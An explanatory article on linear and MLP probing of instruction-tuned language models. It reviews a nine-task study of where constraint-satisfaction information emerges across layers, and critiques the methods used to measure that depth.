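# Where structural and semantic task information appears in the layers of instruction-tuned language models

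## What does it mean for task information to appear at a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar blocks called layers. Most models the public uses have also had instruction tuning, which is further training on requests such as "write four words" or "write a positive review". To find where in the stack information about a request becomes available, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers from one layer at a time and measure how often it is right. A probe might detect whether a response has the right length from an early layer, but detect the response's sentiment only from a much later one.

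Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) did this for nine kinds of request in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They studied small models from 2024, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not hold for the much larger systems of 2026.

### One prompt in a transformer

One of the nine tasks uses the prompt "Generate a sentence with 4 words". Rocchetti and Ferrara give "The sky is blue." as a response that follows it and "I love music." as one that does not. Before the model processes the text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token then gets a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models in the study, and 896 in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest.

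The layers change these vectors step by step. Llama has 32 of them, Gemma 2 2B has 26 and Qwen has 24. A layer consists of an attention step and an MLP step (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own). Attention carries information between token positions: at the position of "blue", it can bring in something from the "4" in the prompt. The MLP step transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

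$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ denotes the initial vectors and $h_\ell$ the vectors after layer $\ell$. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. The running sum is the residual stream, a term Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. So if a classifier can detect some information at layer 3, there is a fair chance that another can still detect it at layer 20.

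Chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this left-to-right or causal language modelling. When a model answers "The sky is blue", the activation at "sky" can depend on the prompt, "The" and "sky", but not on "is blue". Every layer at that position can therefore contain at most a prediction of the finished sentence's length.

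Causal attention also let Rocchetti and Ferrara study each model without having it generate its own responses. They collected responses beforehand from four language models and existing text collections, then ran each prompt and response through the model together in a single pass. The activations at each position are the same ones the model would have computed if it had generated those tokens itself.

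### What instruction tuning and chat templates add

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given "Generate a sentence with 4 words", a base model might well continue with another exercise, as if the prompt came from a worksheet. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with suitable responses, so that a response becomes the likely continuation. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for open models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat-trained model still only continues a sequence of tokens.

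A chat template turns a conversation into such a sequence by putting one special marker before the user's message, usually another after it, and another where the assistant's turn begins. Rocchetti and Ferrara sort the positions from there on into three groups. The connector positions lie between the end of the prompt and the start of the response, the body positions hold the response, and the end-of-sequence position holds the token that closes it. A researcher therefore has to choose a position as well as a layer, or average over several positions, as Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*.

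### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without affecting it, since training changes only the probe.

For a yes-or-no label the usual linear probe is a logistic regression. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a clean statement of it, which in the notation above becomes

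$$p(y=1 \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b_\ell$, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Here $y=1$ means "the response meets the request", and the probe predicts this when the number is above 0.5. Training finds the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant that best fit a set of labelled examples. For Llama, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers per layer, enough to memorise many examples, so accuracy is only meaningful on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained on 70% of their data and kept 15% for choosing between probes and 15% for the test.

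Interpreting a score also requires knowing the chance level. Half of the responses in the nine-task data meet their request and half do not, so random guessing would score 0.5. With three equally common classes, it would score a third. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, gives the example of an imaginary result of 87.8, which cannot be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

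Fitting a separate probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy over depth. In an early example, Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classification network. The probe error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

Information appears at a layer when it is in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. Later layers change the form of the information but cannot add to it, since everything a network can extract from a photograph is already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but a person could not use it to decide whether to run.

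In a transformer there is a second way for information to appear, because attention can bring it to a position that did not have it before. The initial vector at "blue" contains nothing about the "4" in the prompt. A rise in accuracy at that position may mean that the information has just arrived or that it has just changed form, and the curve looks the same either way. (Which point on the curve to name as the layer of emergence, the first above some threshold or the peak, is a choice that can change the answer.)

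An MLP probe puts a small nonlinear layer between the activation and the probe's output. In the nine-task study this layer had 128 units, which gave the probe more than half a million parameters for Llama. The added layer lets the probe divide the space of activations with a curved boundary, whereas a linear probe is limited to a flat one. This extra power makes success harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a complex probe may show that a property can be computed from the activations without showing that the model has encoded it there, since the probe may have done the computing. A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form the probe cannot use. For this reason, Waldis and colleagues treat linear accuracy as a lower bound.

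### Kinds of request

The nine tasks fall into four types.

| Type of constraint | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | the form of the response | exactly 4 words; a valid JSON object |
| Lexical | the presence or absence of a given word | a sentence without "house" |
| Semantic | meaning | a news text about sports; a positive review |
| Style | manner | formal register; a non-toxic comment |

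JSON is a standard data format with braces and quotation marks in prescribed places. A short program can check the structural and lexical requests by counting, searching for a word or trying to parse the JSON, and Rocchetti and Ferrara labelled them this way. For topic, sentiment, register and toxicity, they used labels from existing datasets. Benchmarks of instruction following make a similar distinction. *ComplexIF* (2026), for instance, uses a program to check its format constraints and a language model to judge its semantic ones.

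Beyond that, usage is inconsistent. *SEIF* (2026) treats length as part of structural layout and puts response markup in a separate category. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) puts JSON under format, and tone and register under style. *EIFBENCH* (2025) includes correct grammar among its format constraints, whereas *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores formatting and syntax separately.

The structural constraints in the table have little to do with syntax, the grammatical structure of sentences. "The sky is blue" and "Stop that dog now" have different grammatical structures, but both have four words. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed vectors that represent whole sentences. They classified sentence length as a surface property, because it can be found from the tokens without any knowledge of language, and the depth of a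 sentence's grammatical tree as syntax. Long sentences tend to have deep trees in ordinary text, so they had to choose examples that broke this link, such as a 22-token sentence with a tree only five levels deep. JSON validity is a slightly awkward case, since JSON has its own grammar, with brackets that must close, but this is not the grammar of English. Detecting word count with a probe in the first layers doesn't show that the model has parsed the sentence by then.

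### Three things a probe might pick up

Suppose a probe correctly judges whether responses to "Generate a sentence with 4 words" have done what the prompt asked. It may have picked up which task the prompt requested, or a property of the text such as its length, or the relation between them, namely that the text satisfies the request. Only the relation deserves the name of constraint satisfaction, and it takes some care to isolate it. The simplest arrangement crosses requests with responses:

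| Request | Response | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | The sky is blue. | yes |
| 4 words | I love music. | no |
| 3 words | I love music. | yes |
| 3 words | The sky is blue. | no |

A probe that knows only the request scores 50% here, and so does one that knows only the length of the text.

A linear probe still cannot detect whether the request matches the text if the activation merely contains the two side by side. The probe's score is then a sum of two parts, $r_4$ or $r_3$ for the request (with the constant folded in) and $t_4$ or $t_3$ for the text. For the probe to get every row right, $r_4+t_4$ and $r_3+t_3$ must be positive, and $r_4+t_3$ and $r_3+t_4$ must be negative. But both pairs add up to $r_4+r_3+t_4+t_3$, which cannot be both positive and negative. An MLP probe, however, can compute the match itself. So when a linear probe succeeds on data of this kind, some earlier step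 in the model must have combined the request with the text.

The nine-task study takes the same approach, and most of its failures are good responses to a different request. For example, a sentence that correctly answers a request for 20 words is used as a failure for a prompt asking for five. This safeguard depends on balanced swapping. If long sentences appear more often as failures than as successes, length alone starts to predict the label.

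Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how misleading a probe's accuracy can be when reasoning type is not varied independently of dataset. They probed Qwen3-14B for whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning, and at layer 32 of 40 the probe was right every time. But each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, and a probe for the name of the dataset was also right every time. After they removed the linear traces of dataset, number of answer options and response length from the activations, accuracy dropped to about a third, which is chance. The perfect score was therefore no evidence that the model represents reasoning type. The drop does not quite prove that the model lacks such a representation, because the two labels coincided and removing one was bound to remove the other.

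Even researchers who study whether a response satisfies its instructions define satisfaction differently. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) separate the instruction from the task it accompanies and label only whether the response satisfied the instruction. Their probes did little better than chance on instruction types absent from the training data. Rocchetti and Ferrara object that labeling only the instruction can leave out the rest of the prompt, and they judge the response against the whole prompt.

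Task information is decodable at a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer on held-out examples clearly better than chance. This does not show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on what the model writes next.

In the nine-task study, probes for character count, word count, valid JSON and word exclusion exceeded 90% accuracy within the first layers. Probes for word inclusion, topic, sentiment, register and toxicity reached their peak accuracy only in later layers.

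## What did the nine-task study find?

Besides the order in which tasks appear across the layers, Rocchetti and Ferrara studied whether instruction tuning gives a model one general mechanism for checking that a response meets a request, or whether the model draws on different language skills for different requests, such as keeping track of length or recognising an angry tone. They argue that there is no general mechanism, and the layer curves are part of their evidence.

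### The tasks and the data

Each task in the study has five prompt templates, and each template is combined with every option in the task's list. Word count, for example, has 20 options and therefore 100 prompts.

| Task | Options | Source of the responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 or 280 | language models, web text | a program counts |
| Word count | every number from 2 to 21 | language models, web text | a program counts |
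| JSON format | ten subjects, such as an animal, a fruit or a historical event | language models | a program parses the text |
| Word inclusion | 16 words, including "the", "dog" and "smoker" | language models, web text | a program searches |
| Word exclusion | the same 16 words | language models, web text | a program searches |
| Topic | world, sports, business, technology | AG News | dataset label |
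| Sentiment | positive, negative | IMDB and Amazon reviews | dataset label |
| Register | formal, informal | CoEdIT, a text-editing dataset | dataset label |
| Toxicity | toxic, non-toxic | Civil Comments, a set of online comments | dataset label |

The model-generated responses came from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama and Gemma are also two of the three models studied, so they processed some text they had generated. The third, Qwen2.5 0.5B, processed only text from other models and from people.

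The study took its labels from a program for every structural and lexical task, and from a dataset for every semantic and style task. A word count is exact, but people disagree about what is toxic or informal, so even an excellent probe would get some of those labels "wrong". This could explain part of the gap between the two groups of tasks.

Most failures are good responses swapped in from another option, so the difficulty of probing depends on how different the options are. If the swaps are random, the requested and actual word counts in a failed example differ by seven on average, and by one word in only a tenth of cases. A probe could therefore do quite well with only a rough estimate of length. The character-count options are at least 20 characters apart.

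The swap makes less sense for JSON. A valid JSON description of a fruit is still valid JSON when the prompt asked for a vehicle. Either the failures for this task came from somewhere else, or they are valid JSON about the wrong subject, in which case the "JSON format" probe actually detects subject matter. Word exclusion has a similar problem, since a text written without "dog" will usually not contain "smoker" either. The word search is also a bit crude. Taken literally, the test that Rocchetti and Ferrara list would find "is" in any text that contains "this".

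### What the probes had to work with

Rocchetti and Ferrara trained their probes on the output of each attention step and each MLP step, before it is added to the running total in the residual stream. Information that layer 3 adds to the stream tends to stay there, but layer 20's attention and MLP outputs contain it only if layer 20 computes it again or copies it. A falling curve therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the information.

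The nine-task study used linear and MLP probes at the connector, body and end-of-sequence positions. With two steps per layer, there are 12 combinations per layer. If each combination had its own probe, there would be 384 accuracies per task for Llama, 312 for Gemma and 288 for Qwen.

### Early tasks and late tasks

Accuracy on word exclusion passes 90% within the first layers, as it does on the three structural tasks. Accuracy on word inclusion peaks later, with the semantic and style tasks, even though both word tasks use the same 16 words and the same search to check for them. Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret the overall order of the tasks as one of complexity.

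The nine-task study describes the early tasks by the layer where they cross a threshold and the late tasks by the layer where they peak. A single curve could cross 90% at layer 2 and still rise slowly to its maximum at layer 25.

The study also reports each task's mean accuracy in each model, which ranges from 0.82 to 0.84 for character count and from 0.60 to 0.69 for topic. Accuracy for character count passes 0.9 almost immediately, so its means look oddly low. This is probably because they pool all layers, both kinds of probe and all three groups of positions.

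At the connector positions the model has not yet processed any of the response. The response may be a good one or a swapped one, with equal probability, so a probe can only guess. (The study's own timing results show accuracy at baseline until the response begins.) Suppose that the three groups of positions count equally, and that the probes are almost perfect at the other two. The mean is then

$$\frac{0.5 + 1 + 1}{3} \approx 0.83,$$

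which is about where the three tasks with the highest means are.

The standard deviations for those three tasks, which are between 0.20 and 0.24, fit this too. Accuracies that lie between 0.5 and 1 and average 0.83 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.24, and only when a third of them are 0.5 and the rest are 1. If accuracy rose steadily through the layers from 0.66 to 1, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be only about 0.10.

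So for these tasks "early" may mean that the probes are at their ceiling throughout. Once there is some response to work with, they get nearly everything right at nearly every layer. This is an inference from summary figures, and it depends on the equal weighting. With that assumption, a mean of $m$ implies an average accuracy of $(3m-0.5)/2$ outside the connector:

| Task | Reported mean, lowest to highest model | Implied mean outside the connector |
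|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.98 to 1.01 |
| Topic | 0.60 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.79 |

An accuracy of 1.01 is impossible, so the assumptions cannot be exactly right, though a connector accuracy of 0.52 instead of 0.50 would remove the problem. The implied topic accuracy is an average over all layers, and the best layer may do much better. Still, the comparison suggests that topic, which peaks in a later layer than character count, is also harder for these probes in general.

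### The case against one shared mechanism

Rocchetti and Ferrara report that general probes trained on all nine tasks consistently did worse than specialist probes trained on one task each. If a model had a single internal signal for "this response meets the request", a general probe should do about as well as the specialists. In an apparent exception, the general probe's mean is higher than the topic specialist's in all three models. This comparison may be unfair, because the general probe's mean may include easier tasks that raise it, while the topic specialist's mean covers only topic.

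Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested specialist probes on tasks other than their own. The probes transferred weakly, and mostly between tasks that call for similar skills. In Llama the probes picked up signals specific to the constraint, while in Qwen they depended heavily on features that serve ordinary text prediction. This specificity was correlated with how well probes transferred between tasks.

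These results are what one would expect without a shared mechanism, but they don't quite rule one out. For example, the activations could contain a weak shared signal that allows 70% accuracy on any task, and a strong separate signal for each task that allows 95%. A specialist probe would then learn mainly the strong signal for its own task. Even though the shared signal existed, the specialist would do badly on other tasks, and on its own task it would beat a general probe that had to compromise between all nine.

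A more direct test is to leave one type of instruction out of the training data, so that the probe has to rely on something the other types share. Heo and colleagues did this with five types, such as including a keyword or ending with a set phrase. They scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. On the type left out, the four models' averages at the last prompt token ranged from 0.50 to 0.56. The best single result was 0.68, for keyword inclusion, and several were below 0.5. When the training data included the instruction type and only the task was new, the same kind of probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88.

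Because five types is a small sample, Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25, and the probes still failed on new types. They concluded that there is probably no "global" direction for instruction following. Rocchetti and Ferrara present their study partly as a challenge to the "instruction-following dimension" in this earlier work, but the results of both studies suggest that there is no universal signal.

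Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found something similar for a different label in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave models two conflicting instructions, one in the developer's system prompt and one from the user, and probed for which the model would follow. For example, one instruction might ask for JSON and the other for plain prose. In Qwen2.5 7B, a larger relative of the Qwen model in the nine-task study, the probes' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) averaged 0.68 within a category of constraints and 0.50 when tested on another category. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56.

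Their study also shows why a general probe needs a careful baseline. With all the conflicts pooled, the best probe for Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.95. But a classifier given only which conflict was in the prompt, how the two instructions were phrased and which side gave each one reached 0.75, because the model follows some instructions much more often than others. The even split between successes and failures in the nine-task data avoids most of this problem.

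### How much do the tasks overlap?

Comparing accuracies is an indirect way to find out whether two tasks rely on the same information. Rocchetti and Ferrara also compared the parts of the activation space that the probes use. A linear probe uses one direction in this space, and other directions may work nearly as well, so they collected several with iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats a set level. The removed directions together span a subspace for the task. (In a separate ablation experiment, they found that removing one task's subspace affected only a few of the others, and often not in both directions.)

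They then pooled test activations, taking them from the layer and positions where each task's best linear probe had worked. Call this pool $X$, with one activation per row, and let the rows of $P_i$ be directions at right angles that span the subspace of task $i$. The part of the pool that lies in this subspace is

$$\mathrm{View}_i = (X P_i^{T})\,P_i .$$

This gives nine versions of the same data, each keeping only what one task's linear probes can use.

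They compared two versions using projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) developed this method in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* to compare networks whose individual units do not correspond. Ordinary canonical correlation analysis finds one direction in each dataset such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, which gives a list of correlations $\rho^{(1)}, \rho^{(2)}, \dots$, each between 0 and 1.

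A plain average of these correlations treats every pair as equally important. Morcos and colleagues found that many of the pairs are noise, so that the average makes two networks look less alike than they are. They therefore give each pair a weight $\alpha_i$, according to how much of the original data its direction accounts for. The weights add up to 1, and the distance between datasets $L_1$ and $L_2$ is

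$$d(L_1, L_2) = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho^{(i)} .$$

A distance of 0 means that each dataset is a linear transformation of the other, and a distance of 1 means that they have no linear relationship. Morcos and colleagues note that the measure is not symmetric, because the weights come from $L_1$ alone. Getting a single distance for a pair of tasks therefore requires picking an order or averaging the distances from both orders.

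No two of the nine tasks were very close to each other in any of the models. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as evidence that each constraint relies on a largely distinct subspace. They then ran a hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest tasks first and builds larger groups from there.

| Model | Groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma | character count, word count, JSON, register, sentiment |
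| | word inclusion, word exclusion, topic, toxicity |
| Llama | character count |
| | JSON, word inclusion, topic, register |
| | word count, word exclusion, sentiment, toxicity |
| Qwen | character count, word count, JSON |
| | word exclusion, toxicity |
| | topic, register |
| | word inclusion, sentiment |

Rocchetti and Ferrara see some recurring groupings among the tasks, such as word exclusion with toxicity (both involve keeping something out) and the structural tasks with each other. They suggest that models consistently encode certain basic categories of skills and combine them in different ways.

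The groups give this little support. Word exclusion and toxicity are the only pair that share a group in all three models. The structural tasks are together in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama each of the three is in a different group. And a clustering algorithm produces groups from any set of distances, including random ones, so some matches will occur by luck. Of the 36 possible pairs of tasks, 16 share a group in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 6 in Qwen. Shuffling the tasks at random among groups of the same sizes would on average leave

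$$36 \times \frac{16}{36} \times \frac{12}{36} \times \frac{6}{36} \approx 0.9$$

pairs together in all three models, and the actual number is one. Comparing the models two at a time gives ten matches in total, which is also exactly what random shuffling would give on average.

The large distances are better evidence against a shared mechanism than the groups are for shared skills. Even so, two probes can use different directions without the model having two separate representations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three kinds of linear probe to the same label in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes reached 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97 at their best layers, but the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of their directions ranged from only 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction. Iterative nullspace projection reduces this problem by collecting many directions for each task, but how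 many it collects depends on the level at which it stops.

### Limitations

Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that their comparison of subspaces mixes layers. Successive layers can rotate or distort how information is laid out, so a direction that is meaningful at layer 5 may be less meaningful at layer 25. They argue that the clustering still groups related tasks across distant layers. That is not much reassurance, because the three models agree so little on which tasks belong together. Misalignment between layers could also make two tasks look more distinct than they are.

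The task signals were clearer in Llama, the largest model, and the researchers tentatively suggest that larger models organise their separate skills better, without moving towards one unified signal. But the three models come from three developers and differ in much more than size, so a comparison within one family would be cleaner. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and *Gemma 2* (2024) describes three. The smallest Gemma 2 model, the "2B" model used in the nine-task study, has 2.6 billion parameters in total.

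Each prompt in the study contains a single requirement. People often set several at once, and Rocchetti and Ferrara give the example of a formal email of under 50 words that avoids the word "meeting". They leave the question of how a model handles competing requirements to later work.

The researchers describe their experiments as primarily diagnostic. They propose using the subspaces to steer a model by changing its activations as it writes, but they have not tried this. For word count, there is some reason to think that detection and control happen at different depths. In *How Instruction-Tuning Imparts Length Control*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2025) found that instruction tuning improves Llama's control of length mainly through its deeper layers.

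## How is the depth of emergence measured, and how far does the answer depend on the method?

To say that a task "emerges" at layer 5, researchers need a rule for picking one layer from the curve of probe accuracy across layers, and the choice of rule can change which of two tasks comes first. The accuracies also depend on the kind of probe, and even on how researchers scale the activations before training it.

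### Rules for picking a layer

Let $M_\ell$ be the accuracy at layer $\ell$. The threshold rule picks the first layer with an accuracy above some level $\tau$, and the peak rule picks the layer with the highest accuracy:

$$\ell_{\text{threshold}} = \min\{\ell : M_\ell > \tau\}, \qquad \ell_{\text{peak}} = \arg\max_\ell M_\ell$$

The threshold for a probe's score can be a round number such as 0.9, or it can come from the data. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 48-layer protein-structure model by shuffling the labels and refitting the probe at every layer, 100 times. Each layer's threshold was the 96th smallest of its 100 scores, which a probe fitted to shuffled labels would exceed about 5% of the time.

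Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used a measure called the expected layer to study BERT, a 2018 transformer. They were concerned that a probe on one layer can miss information spread over several. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) gives some evidence of such spreading. When its probes could weight all the layers freely, the weights mostly changed smoothly from one layer to the next, as if the model added and removed the information gradually.

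Tenney and colleagues therefore made their probes cumulative. The probe for layer $\ell$ takes a weighted mixture of all layers from the initial vectors (layer 0) up to $\ell$, and training sets the weights. If $C_\ell$ is this probe's score and $L$ is the number of layers, the gain at each layer and the expected layer are

$$\Delta_\ell = C_\ell - C_{\ell-1}, \qquad \bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

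Tenney and colleagues measured depth by averaging the layer numbers in two ways, weighting each layer either by the improvement it brings or by its mixture weight. The two measures put the same tasks at different depths in the same model.

Cumulative probes would suit the nine-task study, because the attention and MLP outputs that it probed do not accumulate from layer to layer.

### Two invented curves

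Here are made-up accuracies for two tasks in a model with eight layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Task B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With a threshold of 0.90, task A emerges at layer 2 and task B at layer 5. If emergence is measured by the peak instead, B comes first, at layer 5, and A follows at layer 8. Both orderings describe the curves correctly, because task A is almost fully decodable by layer 2 but continues to improve slowly until layer 8.

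Suppose the cumulative probes score 0.50 on the initial vectors, follow the curves while they rise, and stay level where B's curve falls. The expected layer is then $0.77/0.45 \approx 1.7$ for A and $1.36/0.43 \approx 3.2$ for B, so A comes before B, as it does with the threshold. However, more information at the start makes a task look later, because the formula counts only what the layers add. If the initial vectors alone had given 0.75 for task A, its expected layer would be 2.6 instead of 1.7.

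Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used one more rule as a backup. It picks the first layer that reaches 90% of the total gain over the first layer:

$$\ell_{90} = \min\{\ell : M_\ell \ge M_{\text{first}} + 0.9\,(\max_{k} M_k - M_{\text{first}})\}$$

This gives layer 7 for A and layer 5 for B, so B is first again.

Mixing the rules, as Rocchetti and Ferrara did, is worse than choosing either one. A curve that crosses a threshold first does so at or before its peak, so the late group, which they described by its peaks, tends to look later than it would under a single threshold. The difference between the two groups may well be real, but establishing it requires applying one rule to all nine tasks.

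### Weak signals and flat curves

A weak signal crosses a threshold later than a strong one even if both start at the same layer. Suppose two accuracies begin at 0.5 and rise in equal steps over five layers, one to 0.95 and the other to 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, the stronger signal emerges at layer 3 and the weaker one at layer 5. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend simulating pairs of signals that differ only in strength to see how large a delay this produces. They recommend attributing an observed delay to timing only if it is larger than the simulated one.

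Of the nine tasks, topic is the most likely to have this problem, because its average accuracy is the lowest in all three models. If the topic probes never got above 0.85, they would fall short of a 0.9 threshold at every layer, even if they reached 0.85 at layer 1.

The peak rule has its own problem with tasks that are too easy. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.98 at all 32 layers of Llama and the test set has 1,000 examples. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

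$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{1000}} \approx 0.004,$$

so the measurements will range from about 0.97 to 0.99, and the "best layer" is simply the one that got luckiest. Real results behave like this too. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. With one random seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another seed they scored 97.38% and 97.48%, and the order flipped.

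One remedy is to report a range of layers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, lists all layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak. For one label, whether Qwen3-1.7B would correctly answer a question about an obscure fact, this range covered nearly the whole network, so Kazei concluded that the peak was "not a per-depth claim".

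A threshold rule can't distinguish depths when every layer passes the threshold. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested whether their protein model located binding sites, the pockets where other molecules attach, at different depths for familiar and unfamiliar proteins. Probes detected the sites at all 48 layers for all four groups of proteins, so the threshold rule put every group at the first layer. The researchers reported that this rule, their main measure, was uninformative. The 90% rule, which they had chosen in advance as a backup, gave layers between 14 and 22 for the same groups with their main set of activations.

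In the nine-task study, the average accuracies for character count, word exclusion and JSON validity suggest near-perfect accuracy almost everywhere once the response has begun. If so, the curves show that the information is decodable by the first layer that Rocchetti and Ferrara measured, but they cannot show where it emerged or which of the three tasks comes first.

When a threshold is close to chance, there is a further risk. Each layer usually adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and a lucky score at one layer often comes with lucky scores at the next few. Requiring several layers in a row to pass is therefore weaker protection than it seems. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated a weak signal that began at stage 20 of 65. A rule that required three consecutive passes found it at stage 1, and a rule that required five found it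 at stage 20. They then tried the rules on shuffled labels in the real protein model:

| Consecutive layers required | How often shuffled labels "emerged" |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 70% |
| 3 | 12 to 17% |
| 5 | 4 to 7% |

The nine-task study is fairly safe from this error. With half of the responses in each class and a reasonably large test set, chance will not produce an accuracy of 0.9.

### Models with different numbers of layers

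Layer 6 is a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5 0.5B but less than a fifth of the way through Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers therefore often use relative depth $\ell/L$, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Tenney and colleagues found some support for this measure when they compared two sizes of BERT, because the information for each task seemed to appear at a similar relative depth in both.

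Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured relative depth in five Qwen2.5 models with 24 to 36 layers. Their probes predicted, before a model had answered a question, whether ten sampled answers would be inconsistent. They compared factual questions with mathematical reasoning, and counted a probe as informative when its AUROC reached 0.65.

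They first measured only five depths, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the layers. Factual questions came earlier by 13.6 percentage points on average, but a permutation test gave a borderline p-value of 0.052. They then measured 21 depths and required two consecutive passes. The gap grew to 21.3 points, with a p-value of 0.004. For nine of the eleven sets of factual results, the probe was already informative at 5% depth, which the coarse grid could only have recorded as 25%. (Ghosh and colleagues chose the finer grid after seeing the first result, so it is a follow-up and not an independent test.)

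Using relative depth doesn't align results across models when their curves have different shapes. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) compares how two one-billion-parameter models distinguish idiomatic sentences from ordinary ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the distinction was weak in the early layers and clear from the middle onwards. In Gemma 3 1B, it was clearest at the input and in the early layers and then faded, so an average of the two curves would describe neither model.

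### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising labels. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

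In ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units were equally good at the real task, but not equally selective:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective at layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from layer 1, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech. Layer 1's slightly higher accuracy may therefore be weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

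Two papers give reasons to be cautious about selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control task. The best possible model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that adapts a language model with a prompt instead of adding a classifier. The probe reached 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real one, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison. Baselines with random models had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the representations themselves may help with a control task, in which case success on it would not be due to the probe alone.

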